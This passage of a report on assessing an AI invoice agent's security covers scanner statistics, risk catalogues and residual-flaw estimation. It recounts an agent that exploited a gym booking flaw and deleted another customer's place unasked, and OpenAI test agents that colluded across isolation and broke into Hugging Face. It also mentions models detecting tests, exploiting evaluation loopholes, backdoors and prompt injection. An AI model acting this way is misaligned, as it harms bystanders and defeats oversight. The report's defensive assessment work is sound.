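| SkillSpector, LLM off (Wang and colleagues) | 0% | 0.6% | 1.01 | 10.0% |
| Best text classifier (Wang and colleagues) | 95.6% | 62.4% | 0.12 | 1.3% |

For eight of the eleven, a clean result lowers the 10% by less than two percentage points or not at all. SkillFortify's 14.2% reflects one collection of benign skills that happened to trigger its rules, so a company should not treat a clean result from SkillFortify as bad news.

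The text classifier shows that a tool can be impractical even when its clean results are strong evidence that a skill is benign. It passed only 38% of benign skills, so a company that used it to choose skills would have to reject or examine most of the good ones.

### "Several tools found nothing, so the system is probably safe"

A company may accept that one scanner is unreliable and still take comfort when several find nothing. Spelled out, the argument has these premises:

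1. The tools tested the same part of the system, in the version that now runs.
2. For every kind of flaw that matters, at least one of the tools can detect it.
3. Each tool's sensitivity is known for systems like this one and is well above its rate of false alarms.
4. If one tool misses a flaw, the others are no more likely than usual to miss it.
5. A flaw was fairly unlikely before the tests.

If all of these conditions hold, the argument is sound, and the company can multiply the tools' ratios together. Suppose three scanners each have 60% sensitivity and 90% specificity. One clean result has a ratio of 0.4/0.9, or 0.44, and lowers a starting probability of 10% to 4.7%. Three clean results have a combined ratio of 0.44 cubed, or about 0.09, and lower it to 1%. The multiplication is exact only if the false alarms are also independent. If the starting probability were 60%, the same three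 results would lower it to about 12%, which many companies would not call safe.

In practice, the tools have often tested different parts. The effects of clean results for the connector, the skill and the model cannot be multiplied together, because the results concern three different possible flaws. If each part had an independent 10% chance of being flawed, the chance of at least one flaw was 27%. If each clean result halved the risk for its own part, the chance of at least one flaw is now 14%, which is higher than the company's original 10% estimate for any single part.

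Shared blind spots weaken the argument most. Suppose that three scanners again have 60% sensitivity each, but that none of them can detect 30% of flaws, such as server behaviour that leaves the descriptions unchanged. Each scanner's sensitivity to the remaining flaws is 86%. All three together miss about 30% of flaws, whereas independent scanners would miss 6%. Three clean results now lower the probability of a flaw from 10% to 4.4%, hardly better than the 4.7% from one scanner. A fourth scanner of the same type would not help, because it would miss the same 30% of flaws.

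Xiong and Zhang's figures suggest that this happens with real tools. Their published rates imply that about 39% of the 276 skills deserved a flag. A clean result from the LLM scanner alone lowers the probability that a skill deserved one to about 23%. Three clean results would lower it to about 18% if the scanners' errors were independent, but the annotators' judgements put it at 24%, so the other two scanners added no reassurance. The 24% figure is based on 100 unflagged skills, so part of the gap between 18% and 24% could be due to chance.

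Low overlap between scanners' flags does not show that the scanners miss unsafe cases independently of one another. Koc and colleagues found very little overlap, but they counted all flags, including false alarms. Three scanners could flag entirely different harmless skills and all miss the same malicious one. The overlap between confirmed findings is more informative, and testers can use it to estimate how many flaws remain.

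A second test with independent errors also adds little if it is not sensitive. King and colleagues trained their own detector, which examines both the agent's messages and its requests to the operating system during a session. It caught 92.2% of the malicious sessions with 3.8% false alarms, although its training data included the same kinds of attack. Of the 731 malicious sessions, 49 got past both the detector and the Cisco scanner, close to the 48 expected if their errors were independent. But the scanner's ratio is about 1, so a clean scan adds almost no evidence. A clean result from the detector lowers a 10% prior probability of malice to 0.9%, with or without a clean scan.

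### When combining tools helps

A second testing tool helps most when it detects flaws the first cannot. Suppose the connector has a 5% chance of a data-flow flaw and a separate 5% chance of hidden instructions in its descriptions, or about a 10% chance of at least one. A clean result from a tool like VIPER-MCP, which detects 84% of data-flow flaws but no hidden instructions, lowers the total to 5.8%. A clean result from a second data-flow tool could at best lower it to 5%. If the company instead adds a tool that detects 60% of hidden instructions, and that tool also finds nothing, the total falls to 2.9%. These figures ignore false alarms. To choose tools this way, the company has to list the kinds of flaw it is worried about and check which tool can detect each one.

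Adding a tool can only increase the share of flaws that at least one tool flags, but it usually increases false alarms too. In Xiong and Zhang's pool, the LLM scanner alone found 61% of the skills that deserved a flag and wrongly flagged 19% of the rest. Treating a flag from any of the three scanners as a warning would have raised those figures to about 65% and 31%. A company checking one skill may lose an hour to a false alarm, so using all three scanners could be worthwhile. For a registry with 60,000 skills, it would mean thousands of extra reviews.

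The hardest premise for a deployer to satisfy is that the tool's sensitivity is known, since few vendors publish a figure for the deployer's kind of system. If the sensitivity could be anything from 0 to 90% and the specificity is about 95%, a clean result changes a 10% prior probability of a flaw to somewhere between 1% and 10.5%. The company should report the whole range, which includes the possibility that the scan provided no useful information. It can narrow the range by asking the vendor which flaws the tool was tested on and who labelled them. It can also put known flaws into a copy of its own connector and scan the copy. If the scanner misses most of them, a clean result on the real connector means very little.

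## Telling known risks from unknown ones

A company can choose tests only for the kinds of flaw it has thought of or read about. Before testing the invoice agent further, it needs to list those kinds, note how much it knows about each, and get some idea of what the list leaves out. A risk can be in one of four states.

| State | Meaning | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Found | Someone has seen the flaw in this system | Repair it or knowingly accept it |
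| Untested | The kind is known and an adequate test exists, but nobody has run it on this system | Run the test |
| Untestable | The kind is known, but no adequate test exists | Reduce the harm it could do, and watch for a test |
| Unnamed | Nobody has described the kind | Reduce the harm the agent could do by any route, and look for new kinds |

A risk's state can change even if the system doesn't. When Padilla released Corvus, flaws specific to MCP went from untestable to untested for most deployers. If a deployer runs an adequate test and finds nothing, it should record that result instead of a state, along with the tool's sensitivity and the version of the system it tested. The risk becomes untested again when that version changes.

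### Known and unknown unknowns

Donald Rumsfeld popularised a similar division as US defence secretary in 2002. Roughly, a found risk is a known known (something people know that they know), untested and untestable risks are known unknowns (gaps they are aware of), and an unnamed risk is an unknown unknown (a gap they are not aware of).

Rumsfeld's division groups untested risks with untestable ones, although a bigger testing budget would help only with the untested ones. It also doesn't specify whose knowledge counts. When Padilla reported 68 vulnerabilities to the maintainers of MCP servers, most companies using those servers probably didn't know about them. For those companies the flaws were unknown unknowns, even though an email from the maintainers would have revealed them. In the four-state scheme, a kind of flaw is unnamed only if nobody has described it. If a company just hasn't read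 about it, the company's list is incomplete and can be fixed by more reading.

No assessor can check what everyone knows, and attackers may keep their discoveries secret. In practice, a kind of risk is "unnamed" if none of the sources the assessor consulted describes it. The assessor should record which sources they consulted and when, because later sources may describe the risk. For example, a company that assessed its agent in November 2025 could not have used OWASP's list of the main risks to agents, which came out that December.

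Rumsfeld's terms also don't separate kinds of attack, such as prompt injection, from instances, such as a particular message that would work on the invoice agent. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's taxonomy of attacks on AI systems (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), cites a theoretical result that if a model has any chance of behaving in some unwanted way, some prompt will trigger that behaviour. A company can therefore be fairly sure that a successful attack of a known kind exists without knowing a single example. The result doesn't show how hard that prompt is to find. Vassilev and colleagues still see value in testing, because it can block many attacks and make the rest too difficult for some attackers.

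### Sorting the invoice agent's risks

The company can sort its risks in a table, with the parts of the system down the side and the kinds of attack from published catalogues across the top. It marks each cell with a state, or with a reason why that attack cannot affect that part. Three catalogues are a good place to start.

ATLAS, from the US non-profit MITRE, describes the tactics and techniques that attackers use against AI systems. In September 2025, it had 66 techniques and 46 sub-techniques, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2025). It is growing quickly. Cunningham and Dotter (2026) report in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* that a project with 16 companies contributed more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques, and that MITRE now updates ATLAS every month.

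OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, has a much shorter list, the *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025). Its ten entries are goal hijack, tool misuse, identity and privilege abuse, supply chain vulnerabilities, unexpected code execution, memory and context poisoning, insecure communication between agents, cascading failures, exploitation of people's trust in agents, and rogue agents. The current edition is for 2026.

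NIST's taxonomy, last revised in March 2025, groups attacks by the attacker's objective. Indirect prompt injection, the kind of attack that could reach the invoice agent by email, appears under three objectives. A malicious email could stop the agent from working, cause a false payment or expose supplier records, and the company would need a separate test for each outcome.

The invoice agent has eight parts, so OWASP's ten entries give 80 cells, while the September 2025 version of ATLAS would give 896. The company could start with OWASP's list and use the other two catalogues to divide entries that are too broad. Many cells need only a short reason. The invoice agent works alone, for instance, so insecure communication between agents does not apply. Six of the other cells might look like this:

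| Part | Kind of attack | State | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incoming data | Indirect prompt injection that causes a false payment (NIST) | Untested | Testers could email malicious invoices to a copy of the agent and record its payments, but have not done so |
| Connector | Unexpected code execution (OWASP) | Untested | The company has scanned the tool descriptions but not the code |
| Permissions | Identity and privilege abuse (OWASP) | Found | The agent can read all 12,000 supplier records, although each invoice concerns one supplier |
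| Later checks | Exploitation of people's trust in agents (OWASP) | Untested | Nobody has tried a false invoice on staff with a convincing explanation from the agent |
| Model | Backdoor poisoning (NIST) | Untestable | The company cannot search the model for hidden behaviour |
| Model | Rogue agents (OWASP) | Untestable | Good behaviour in a test may not carry over to real use |

The company found the flaw in the permissions without attacking anything. Someone read the agent's access settings and compared them with its job.

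In backdoor poisoning, an attacker tampers with a model or its training data so that the model misbehaves only when its input contains a certain trigger. Vassilev and colleagues note that this behaviour can survive safety training, and that users may be unable to audit a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) the way they would audit open-source code. The trigger could be any phrase in any invoice. The vendor may be able to test for this risk even if the deployer cannot, because it controls the training data and may have better ways to check. The company should ask what the vendor has done before it marks the cell.

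"Rogue agents" are agents that conceal what they do or pursue their own aims. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before deployment. That evidence concerns the most capable models, and a less capable one that only reads invoices may not behave this way. But the company has no reliable way to confirm this, because the obvious check is another test, which the model might also recognize or exploit.

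Several of these marks depend on how broadly the company defines the kind of attack. The prompt injection cell is marked "untested" rather than "untestable" because testers can try published attacks. If the cell covered only messages that an adaptive attacker will devise next month, it would be untestable. A broad definition can make results look better than they are, because a clean result from one narrow test could appear to settle the whole cell. The company can avoid this by splitting the cell in two.

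ATLAS also grades its techniques by maturity, meaning how much evidence there is that they work in practice. "Feasible", for example, means a technique has worked in a research setting. Cunningham and Dotter suggest using the grades to prioritise, which is sensible when a company has hundreds of cells and little time. With a new kind of system, though, a low grade may mean only that attackers have had few chances to use the technique.

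### What the table cannot contain

The table has columns only for kinds of attack that someone has already described. It also has no row for a part that the company forgot to list, such as a second connector that a developer added for a trial. A completed table therefore looks the same whether the catalogues contain nearly all the kinds of attack that matter or only half of them.

Checking each cell separately can miss risks that arise from combinations. Gandhi and colleagues describe two skills, one of which saved passwords in a folder that the other uploaded. Each would have passed in its own cell. The 80 cells in the OWASP table form 3,160 pairs, which is too many to mark. The company could instead trace a few complete routes through the system, such as one in which a supplier's email leaves a note in the agent's memory and the note influences a payment months later.

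Each catalogue is also limited in scope. OWASP (2025) describes its list as a starting point that covers the most critical risks. Vassilev and colleagues call their taxonomy non-exhaustive and leave out design flaws that cause failures without an attacker. A company that relied on the taxonomy alone would have no category for an agent that does damage while trying to help its user.

### The gym's waiting list

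In August 2026 Australia's ABC News reported on such an agent. A man the reports call Andrew was trying out OpenClaw with Anthropic's Claude model and asked it to book a gym class. According to NDTV's *AI Assistant Hacks Gym Booking System, Books Slot And Removes User*, the agent found a flaw in the booking software and booked him in months further ahead than the gym allowed. Andrew was fourth on the waiting list for another class and asked whether he could move to the top. The agent removed another customer from the list without being asked and could not put them back.

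The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026) published advice on the incident a day after ABC's report. It classified the incident as specification gaming, in which an agent achieves its objective through a shortcut that conflicts with what the user meant. ASD and its partner agencies had warned of this in their May guidance, and OWASP had listed rogue agents as a risk eight months before the incident became public.

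The flaw in the booking software was also a known type. The software did not check whether a cancellation came from the member who had made the booking, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Assistant Hacked Gym Booking System, Deleted Stranger's Reservation*. Gulf News' *Who is responsible when an AI agent goes rogue?* reports that security specialists compared this to a common weakness called broken object level authorisation. A tester could have looked for it by logging in as one member and trying to cancel another's booking. The software's maker had probably not tested for this risk before the agent found the flaw.

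Both kinds of risk already had names, but they occurred together in a surprising place. The gym's software company faced an ordinary customer whose software could find a flaw and exploit it within minutes. What happened on Andrew's side is less certain, because the public account rests largely on what he and the agent said, and the software company declined to discuss it. The agent told him that it had removed the other customer while testing its own capabilities. If that was true, the cause may have been a careless experiment rather than a shortcut to his goal, but an agent's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence either way.

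### The break-in at Hugging Face

From 11 to 13 July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). A separate investigation, published in August by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR concluded that the attack seemed to be mainly an attempt to learn how the test was scored.

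For Hugging Face, this was unauthorised access by outsiders, one of the oldest kinds of computer security incident, but the source, another company's experiment, was unexpected. NIST's risk procedure rates the likelihood of an attempted attack partly on adversaries' intent and choice of targets, but nobody at OpenAI had chosen Hugging Face as a target. An assessor who considered only criminals and hostile states would have missed this source. Even without knowing how the agents got in, the invoice agent's company should list possible sources of attack as well as techniques, and include other people's agents among the sources.

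OpenAI's side of the incident is harder to classify. The nearest of OWASP's ten headings is "rogue agents", and none of them names cooperation between agents that are supposed to be isolated. Whether that makes the incident a new kind of risk depends on how much the heading covers. "Rogue agents" is broad enough to fit almost any surprise afterwards, so a match does not show that anyone could have prepared for the incident. It is more useful to ask whether the name of a risk would have led someone to a particular test beforehand. "Broken object level authorisation" would have done so for the gym's software, while "rogue agents" would have given OpenAI a reason to worry but no specific test to run.

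### How unnamed risks get names

Open-ended red teaming is the most direct way to look for new kinds of risk because it does not start from a list of attacks. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) argue in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* that AI companies have largely lost sight of this purpose. Red teaming grew out of an early 19th-century Prussian war game and became a way for armies and intelligence agencies to challenge their own assumptions. According to the paper, red teaming in AI now mostly means searching for flaws in an existing model. The paper recommends that teams from several professions start before anything is built and ask which human actions or omissions could cause failures in real conditions.

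For the invoice agent, the company could bring together an accounts clerk, a buyer, an auditor and a security tester. Majumdar and colleagues recommend that participants state what the system must never do. The clerk might say that the agent must never change a supplier's bank details, and the group could then work out every way that might happen. They should probably do this before reading the catalogues, which could steer them towards familiar attacks. Majumdar and colleagues support their proposal with history and experience from cyber security, but they do not measure whether open-ended teams find more new kinds of risk than conventional ones.

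Public exercises bring in people a developer would not normally employ. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes three from late 2024. The first was open to any adult living in the United States, and 457 people enrolled to attack three language models. Their tasks included getting a meal planner to give harmful food advice and making a film guide reveal spoilers. Participants in the second, chosen from the 30 highest scorers in the first, attacked office software. The third, in Singapore, tested for cultural and linguistic bias across nine countries and languages.

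These exercises were better suited to finding new instances of known kinds of failure than to finding new kinds, because the organisers had largely decided in advance what counted as a failure. The second exercise came closest to a search for new kinds. Its participants worked with six categories of risk from a published list and also had to judge how useful the categories were, so a failure that fit none of them could have suggested a new category. It is hard to tell how often this happened, because Kennedy and colleagues' short paper describes how the exercises worked more than what they found.

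Many of the remaining names come from incidents. Sotiropoulos and colleagues say that OWASP designed its entries in response to incidents, and they give an example for six of the ten. MITRE is trying to shorten the time between an incident and a catalogue entry. In February it investigated OpenClaw, matched the attack patterns to ATLAS techniques and identified the ones attackers depend on (MITRE, 2026). But nobody can learn from an incident until someone notices and reports it. The gym customer who lost a place might have seen only that a booking had disappeared, and IBTimes UK found no sign that anyone had told the customer why.

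### What AI developers commit to

A deployer might hope that the model's developer is already looking for unnamed risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025), by Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI, examines what developers promise in their frameworks, which are company policies for managing catastrophic risks from advanced AI. It scores twelve developers' frameworks on 65 criteria, where 0% means that a policy does not mention something and 100% means that it meets the highest standard.

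All twelve developers scored between 0% and 10% on finding new kinds of risk. Amazon and G42 indicated that red teaming might reveal new risks, and NVIDIA said it might test for "emerging risks", but no developer described a process designed to find them. Most monitored two to four areas chosen in advance, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. The median score for risk identification as a whole was 16%.

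The scores measure written commitments, and Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company may do more in private than it publishes, or less than it promises. The scoring also involves judgement, but the scores range only from 0% to 10%, so different judgements would be unlikely to change the conclusion. SaferAI had helped to write G42's framework, and G42 did no better on this point than the others. The frameworks deal with catastrophes, not invoice fraud, so a low score does not show that a vendor ignores prompt injection. Still, a deployer should not assume that its vendor is searching for unnamed risks unless the vendor can describe how it does so.

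Cohere's framework excludes the risk of AI systems acting autonomously or copying themselves, partly because research on the subject lacks mature methods. The lack of mature methods is a good reason to call the risk untestable, but it is not evidence that the risk is small.

### What an assessor can say about unnamed risks

There is a serious argument for leaving unnamed risks out of an assessment. Assessing a risk means judging how likely it is and how much harm it would do. Both judgements seem to require a description of the risk, and by definition nobody can describe an unnamed one. On this view, an assessor who writes about unnamed risks can only warn that something might go wrong, which applies to every system and helps nobody choose between them.

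A company can say something about the consequences of attacks nobody has described, even though it cannot list them, pick tests for them or defend a figure for their likelihood. The harm depends largely on what the agent is able to do, however the attacker gained control. The payment system's limits prevent any attack through the invoice agent, described or not, from paying out more than 100,000 euros in a day. The agent can leak the 12,000 supplier records it can read, but not staff medical files, which it cannot access. An analysis that starts from possible losses builds on facts like these, and testers can sometimes estimate how many flaws they have missed. The general warning about unknown risks also becomes useful for choosing between systems, since an agent that can pay 100 euros a day is safer against undescribed attacks than one that can pay 100,000.

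This reasoning depends on limits that hold against an attacker. Andrew could not have worked out what his agent might do at the gym, because the website displayed limits that the software behind it did not enforce. The agents in OpenAI's test were supposed to be isolated but exchanged thousands of messages. The payment limit is more dependable because a separate system enforces it and the company can test it, but an unknown attack on the payment system could still get past it. Vassilev and colleagues similarly say that many defences look strong against known attacks but soon fail against unforeseen ones.

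The company can record this in its table by adding a column headed "unnamed" and filling in the worst consequence for each part. For the skill, it would need to find out which files and systems the skill's code can reach on the computer where it runs. If nobody at the company knows, the skill might do more damage than the agent's permissions suggest. The company can check this access without knowing of any attack.

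## Estimating the flaws that testing has not found

Testers can sometimes use the pattern of flaws they found to estimate how much they missed. Four methods suit AI systems, and each estimates something different.

| Method | What the testers need | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Rule of three | A run of independent trials without a failure | The highest failure rate that reasonably fits the result |
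| Good-Turing estimate | A count of how often each result occurred | The chance that the next trial shows something new |
| Capture-recapture | Two teams' separate lists of flaws | The number of flaws neither team found |
| Extreme-value forecasting | The probability of failure for each of several hundred inputs | How bad the worst of many more inputs will be |

### The rule of three

Suppose the company picks 600 supplier emails at random from the past month and runs them through a copy of the invoice agent. Staff check everything the agent does and find no failures. The failure rate may still be above zero, because a rare failure could easily not occur in a sample of 600 emails.

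If the agent fails on a share p of emails, the chance of n trials in a row without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. For 600 clean trials, the exact limit is 0.498% and the rule gives 0.5%. The approximation is worse for small samples. For 10 clean trials, the exact limit is 26% and the rule gives 30%. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a framework for reviewing the harms of medical treatments, recommends the rule for samples larger than 30.

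Even a limit of 0.5% allows an average of two failures a day, since the agent reads 400 emails daily. The 95% figure means that an agent with a failure rate above 0.5% would pass all 600 trials less than 5% of the time. The probability that this agent's rate is below 0.5% may not be 95%, because it also depends on how likely a high rate seemed before the test.

A test run with no failures is much better evidence against common failures than against rare ones. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives a formula for the difference. If an assessor thinks failure rates of 1% and 0.5% are equally likely, 520 clean trials reduce the probability of the higher rate from 50% to 7%. If the two rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the same 520 trials reduce it only to 44%. A system that fails 0.1% of the time has a 59% chance of passing all 520 trials. Testers would need about 3,000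 trials to bring that chance below 5%, but the largest of the eight public test suites Kaur reviewed has 2,100 prompts.

The rule assumes that trials are independent, but attack tests often are not. Suppose the company also tries 600 malicious messages, consisting of 25 versions of each of 24 templates. If the agent resists one version of a template, it will probably resist the others. Kaur uses a standard correction that divides n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of messages per template and ρ is the correlation between their results. With a correlation of 0.1, the 600 messages count as about 176 independent ones, and the upper limit rises to roughly 1.7%. If a red-teamer sends a hundred messages, choosing each one based on the last reply, Kaur counts them as only one trial, and the exact upper limit after one clean trial is 95%.

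The trials must also resemble what the agent will meet in use. Last month's emails probably contained few attacks or none, so their 0.5% limit applies to ordinary mail. Kaur points out that a clean test puts no upper limit on failures in use without some argument connecting test inputs to real ones, because the failures could all come from inputs the test left out. Kaur also compared two public sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries. On a measure of shared wording, the test prompts scored 0.18 for similarity to one another and 0.06 for similarity to the real queries. The queries were a sample of ordinary use, so the comparison does not show how well the prompts match real attacks.

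### The Good-Turing estimate

The rule of three uses only one fact about the trials, that none of them failed. The Good-Turing estimate also uses how often each result occurred. I. J. Good published it in 1953 and credited it to Alan Turing. The chance that the next trial shows something new is about

f₁ / n

where f₁ is the number of different results seen exactly once in n trials.

This is because exactly f₁ of the n trials produced a result that none of the others did, so each of those results was new compared with the rest. If the next trial comes from the same source, independently of the others, its chance of producing a new result should be about f₁/n.

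*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied the estimate to fuzzing, in which a program called a fuzzer feeds huge numbers of generated inputs to a piece of software while other tools check for errors. Böhme compares fuzzing to ecology, where biologists who have caught many insect species only once can expect to catch more new ones. In Böhme's main example, an input's "species" is the path it takes through the code and whether it causes a crash.

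Böhme ran a fuzzer called AFL on an image-processing library. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, it had found 4,944 paths and no crashes. AFL had seen 447 of the paths exactly once, so the estimated chance that the next input would take a new path was 447 divided by 63.6 million, or about 7 in a million. A crash would also have counted as new, so the estimated chance that the next input would cause one was at most about 7 in a million. After 24 hours, that estimate had fallen to about 8 in ten million.

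Testers can use such a figure to decide when to stop. They often have little other guidance. *Assurance in Software Testing* (2018) describes Böhme's meeting with a company whose fuzzer helps to certify medical devices. The certification scheme set no minimum amount of fuzzing and no acceptable level of remaining risk, so individual researchers decided from experience when to stop.

For the invoice agent, the company could record which tools the agent calls for each email, in what order, and whether a clerk judges the outcome correct. Suppose 500 emails produce 12 combinations that occur only once. The chance that the next email produces a new combination is then about 12/500, or 2.4%, which is about ten emails a day. Most new combinations will probably be harmless, so 2.4% is an estimated ceiling on the chance of a new kind of failure. The figure also depends on how finely the company sorts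 the results. If it ignored the order of the tool calls, fewer combinations would occur only once and the estimate would probably fall, even though the agent's behavior had not changed.

The formula assumes that the chance of finding a particular error stays the same throughout the test. AFL breaks this assumption by design, building new inputs from earlier ones that reached new code. The chance therefore rises as the test goes on, and the formula's estimate can be too low. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) calls this adaptive bias and proposes two new classes of estimator to deal with it. Human red-teamers also learn as they go, so their attempts don't fit the formula either.

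### An upper bound that holds on average

*An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, July 2026) applies the same formula to users. If each trial is one user's encounter with a defect during a beta test (an early release to users), f₁/n estimates the chance that the next user will meet a defect that nobody met in the test. This gives more weight to defects that affect many people, so ten defects behind an obscure menu may matter less than one on the sign-in page.

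The method requires a record of how many users encountered each defect, which automatic crash reports can provide. A public bug list is unsuitable because it lists most defects once, however many people they affect. If every defect appears exactly once, the formula gives 100%.

Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas describe f₁/n as a conservative upper bound. They tested it on simulated software with 20 equally likely defects by comparing the estimate with the true chance of meeting an unseen defect.

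| Trials | Average estimate | Average true chance | Samples in which the estimate was high enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 29.3% | 27.7% | 53% |
| 50 | 8.1% | 7.7% | 57% |
| 100 | 0.63% | 0.59% | 89% |

The average estimate is slightly too high in every row, so the bound holds on average. But a company normally has only one sample, and after 25 trials the estimate was too low in 47% of samples.

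Even the 89% in the last row makes the estimate look more reliable than it is. After 100 trials, all 20 defects had turned up in about 89% of samples, so no estimate could have been too low. In the other 11%, at least one defect was still unseen, and each unseen defect had a 5% chance of appearing in the next trial. The estimate was nearly always too low in these samples, because it reaches 5% only if at least five defects have turned up exactly once, which almost never happens that late in the test.

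Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas acknowledge that the estimate is noisy and point to published formulas for the sampling error. A company that needs a dependable upper limit should use one of these formulas to add a margin. They have tested the method only on simulated data.

Repairs can also make the estimate out of date. Suppose a fault at sign-in stops 30% of test users from continuing. According to the paper, the estimate automatically covers defects hidden behind such a fault, because nobody can reach them without getting past it. This is true only until developers repair the fault. Those users will then reach parts of the software they never tried in the test, so the company will need a new estimate.

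### Capture-recapture

A company planning its repairs may want to know how many flaws remain. Capture-recapture estimates this from the overlap between two searches. Ecologists use it to count animals by catching some, marking and releasing them, and then checking how many in a second catch already have marks. Software researchers have applied it to separate inspections of a program.

Suppose two red teams examine the invoice agent without contact. One finds 20 flaws, the other finds 15, and 5 flaws are on both lists. The second team found 5 of the first team's 20, which suggests that it finds about a quarter of all flaws. If its 15 flaws are a quarter of the total, there are 60. Chapman's formula adjusts this calculation for small numbers:

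total = (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) / (m + 1) − 1 = 21 × 16 / 6 − 1 = 55

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of flaws each team found, and m is the number that both found. Together the teams found 30 different flaws, so an estimated 25 remain unfound.

The estimate is imprecise because the teams found so few flaws in common. The usual formula gives a standard error of about 14, so a rough 95% range for the total runs from 30, the number the teams have already found, to about 83. The teams also have to agree on when two reports describe the same flaw. If they had counted 4 in common instead of 5, the estimated total would have been 66.

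The formula assumes that each team is equally likely to find a flaw whether or not the other team found it. If both teams start from the same published attacks, they will find many of the same flaws, and the large overlap will lower the estimate of how many remain. If one team attacks the agent by email and the other examines the connector's code, their lists will overlap little even if each has found nearly everything in its own area, and this will raise the estimate. The table shows these effects when the teams still find 20 and 15 flaws.

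| Flaws in common | Different flaws found | Estimated total | Estimated unfound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25 | 30 | 5 |
| 5 | 30 | 55 | 25 |
| 1 | 34 | 167 | 133 |
| 0 | 35 | 335 | 300 |

The overlap alone doesn't show which bias is present, and both can occur together, so the company has to look at what each team attacked and how. It can reduce the upward bias by giving both teams the same scope and enough time to cover it, and the downward bias by choosing teams that work differently. It should also count only confirmed flaws, because unconfirmed flags, like those the skill scanners produced with little overlap, would make the total meaningless.

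Even teams with different methods will tend to underestimate the total, because some flaws are easier for anyone to find. Suppose an agent has 100 flaws, and each team has a 60% chance of finding each of the 20 easy ones and a 5% chance of finding each of the other 80. Each team would find about 16 flaws, with about 7 in common, and Chapman's formula would give a total of about 35. Most of the flaws left out of that estimate would be hard ones, which a patient attacker might still find.

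A related formula, known as Chao1, needs only one search. It adds f₁²/(2f₂) to the number of things already found, where f₂ is the number seen exactly twice. Böhme used it to estimate how many paths AFL could reach in the image library. His figures imply a total of about 6,400 paths after 12 hours and about 5,200 after 24 hours. By the end of the week AFL had found 5,392 paths, more than the total estimated at 24 hours. Part of the error may arise because AFL's search changes as it runs, as a red team's does.

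### Forecasting from the worst cases in a small test

A message that the agent resists once may still succeed one time in a thousand, which a single recorded pass does not show. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) instead measures each query's elicitation probability, the chance that it produces a particular unwanted behaviour. It then uses the highest probabilities in a small test to forecast the highest in a much larger set of queries.

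The testers first measure the elicitation probability of, say, 1,000 queries and sort them. The highest probability shows roughly what to expect from the worst query in 1,000, and the tenth highest shows what to expect from the worst in 100. They then fit a curve to the ten highest and extend it:

−ln p(n) = c × n^(−k)

Here p(n) is the elicitation probability that only one query in n reaches or exceeds, and c and k are constants estimated by the fit. The curve is a straight line when plotted on suitable scales.

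Suppose that one message in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁴, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻³. The exponent has fallen in size by a quarter, from 4 to 3. According to the formula, it falls by another quarter with each further tenfold increase in messages, to 2.25 for 10,000 messages and about 1.7 for 100,000. The worst of 100,000 messages would therefore succeed about 2% of the time, compared with 0.1% for the worst message in the test.

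The curve comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large or small values. Under fairly general conditions, the largest values in big samples follow one of three patterns, and Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel distribution. They also assume that later queries come from the same source as the test queries, and that attackers don't adapt to the model. A small test might not include enough extreme cases to show the pattern.

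Most of the researchers worked at Anthropic, and they tested the company's own models. They had a model write queries asking how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, then compared their forecasts with results from far larger sets of queries. When they used 900 queries to forecast results for 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across a wider range of test sizes, 72% were. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a standard curve to all the probabilities rather than only the highest ten. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off.

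Most of these experiments measured the probability of one exact answer, which testers can calculate in a single pass if they can see the model's probability for each token. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the team sampled whole replies and looked for keywords. In 75% of cases, they correctly forecast whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

The company with the invoice agent wants to know whether the agent makes a payment, so it would have to run each message repeatedly. Testing 1,000 messages 100 times each takes 100,000 runs. Even then, a message that succeeds one time in 1,000 would have no successes in its 100 runs about 90% of the time. Jones and colleagues suggest saving effort by dropping messages that are unlikely to be among the worst.

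The study used models from 2024, and its forecasts covered at most a thousandfold increase in the number of queries. Jones and colleagues left adaptive attackers and changes in the type of query for later research. Seventeen months later, Kaur still considered it an open question how well adaptive searching can measure rare failures.

### Every estimate depends on who did the sampling

All four methods could give the company correct but very different figures for the same agent. A failure rate from random supplier emails applies to the emails suppliers normally send. A forecast from generated messages applies to more messages from the same generator, and a count based on two red teams covers flaws that similar teams could find. None of these figures is the chance that a deliberate attacker succeeds, because such an attacker would choose messages differently.

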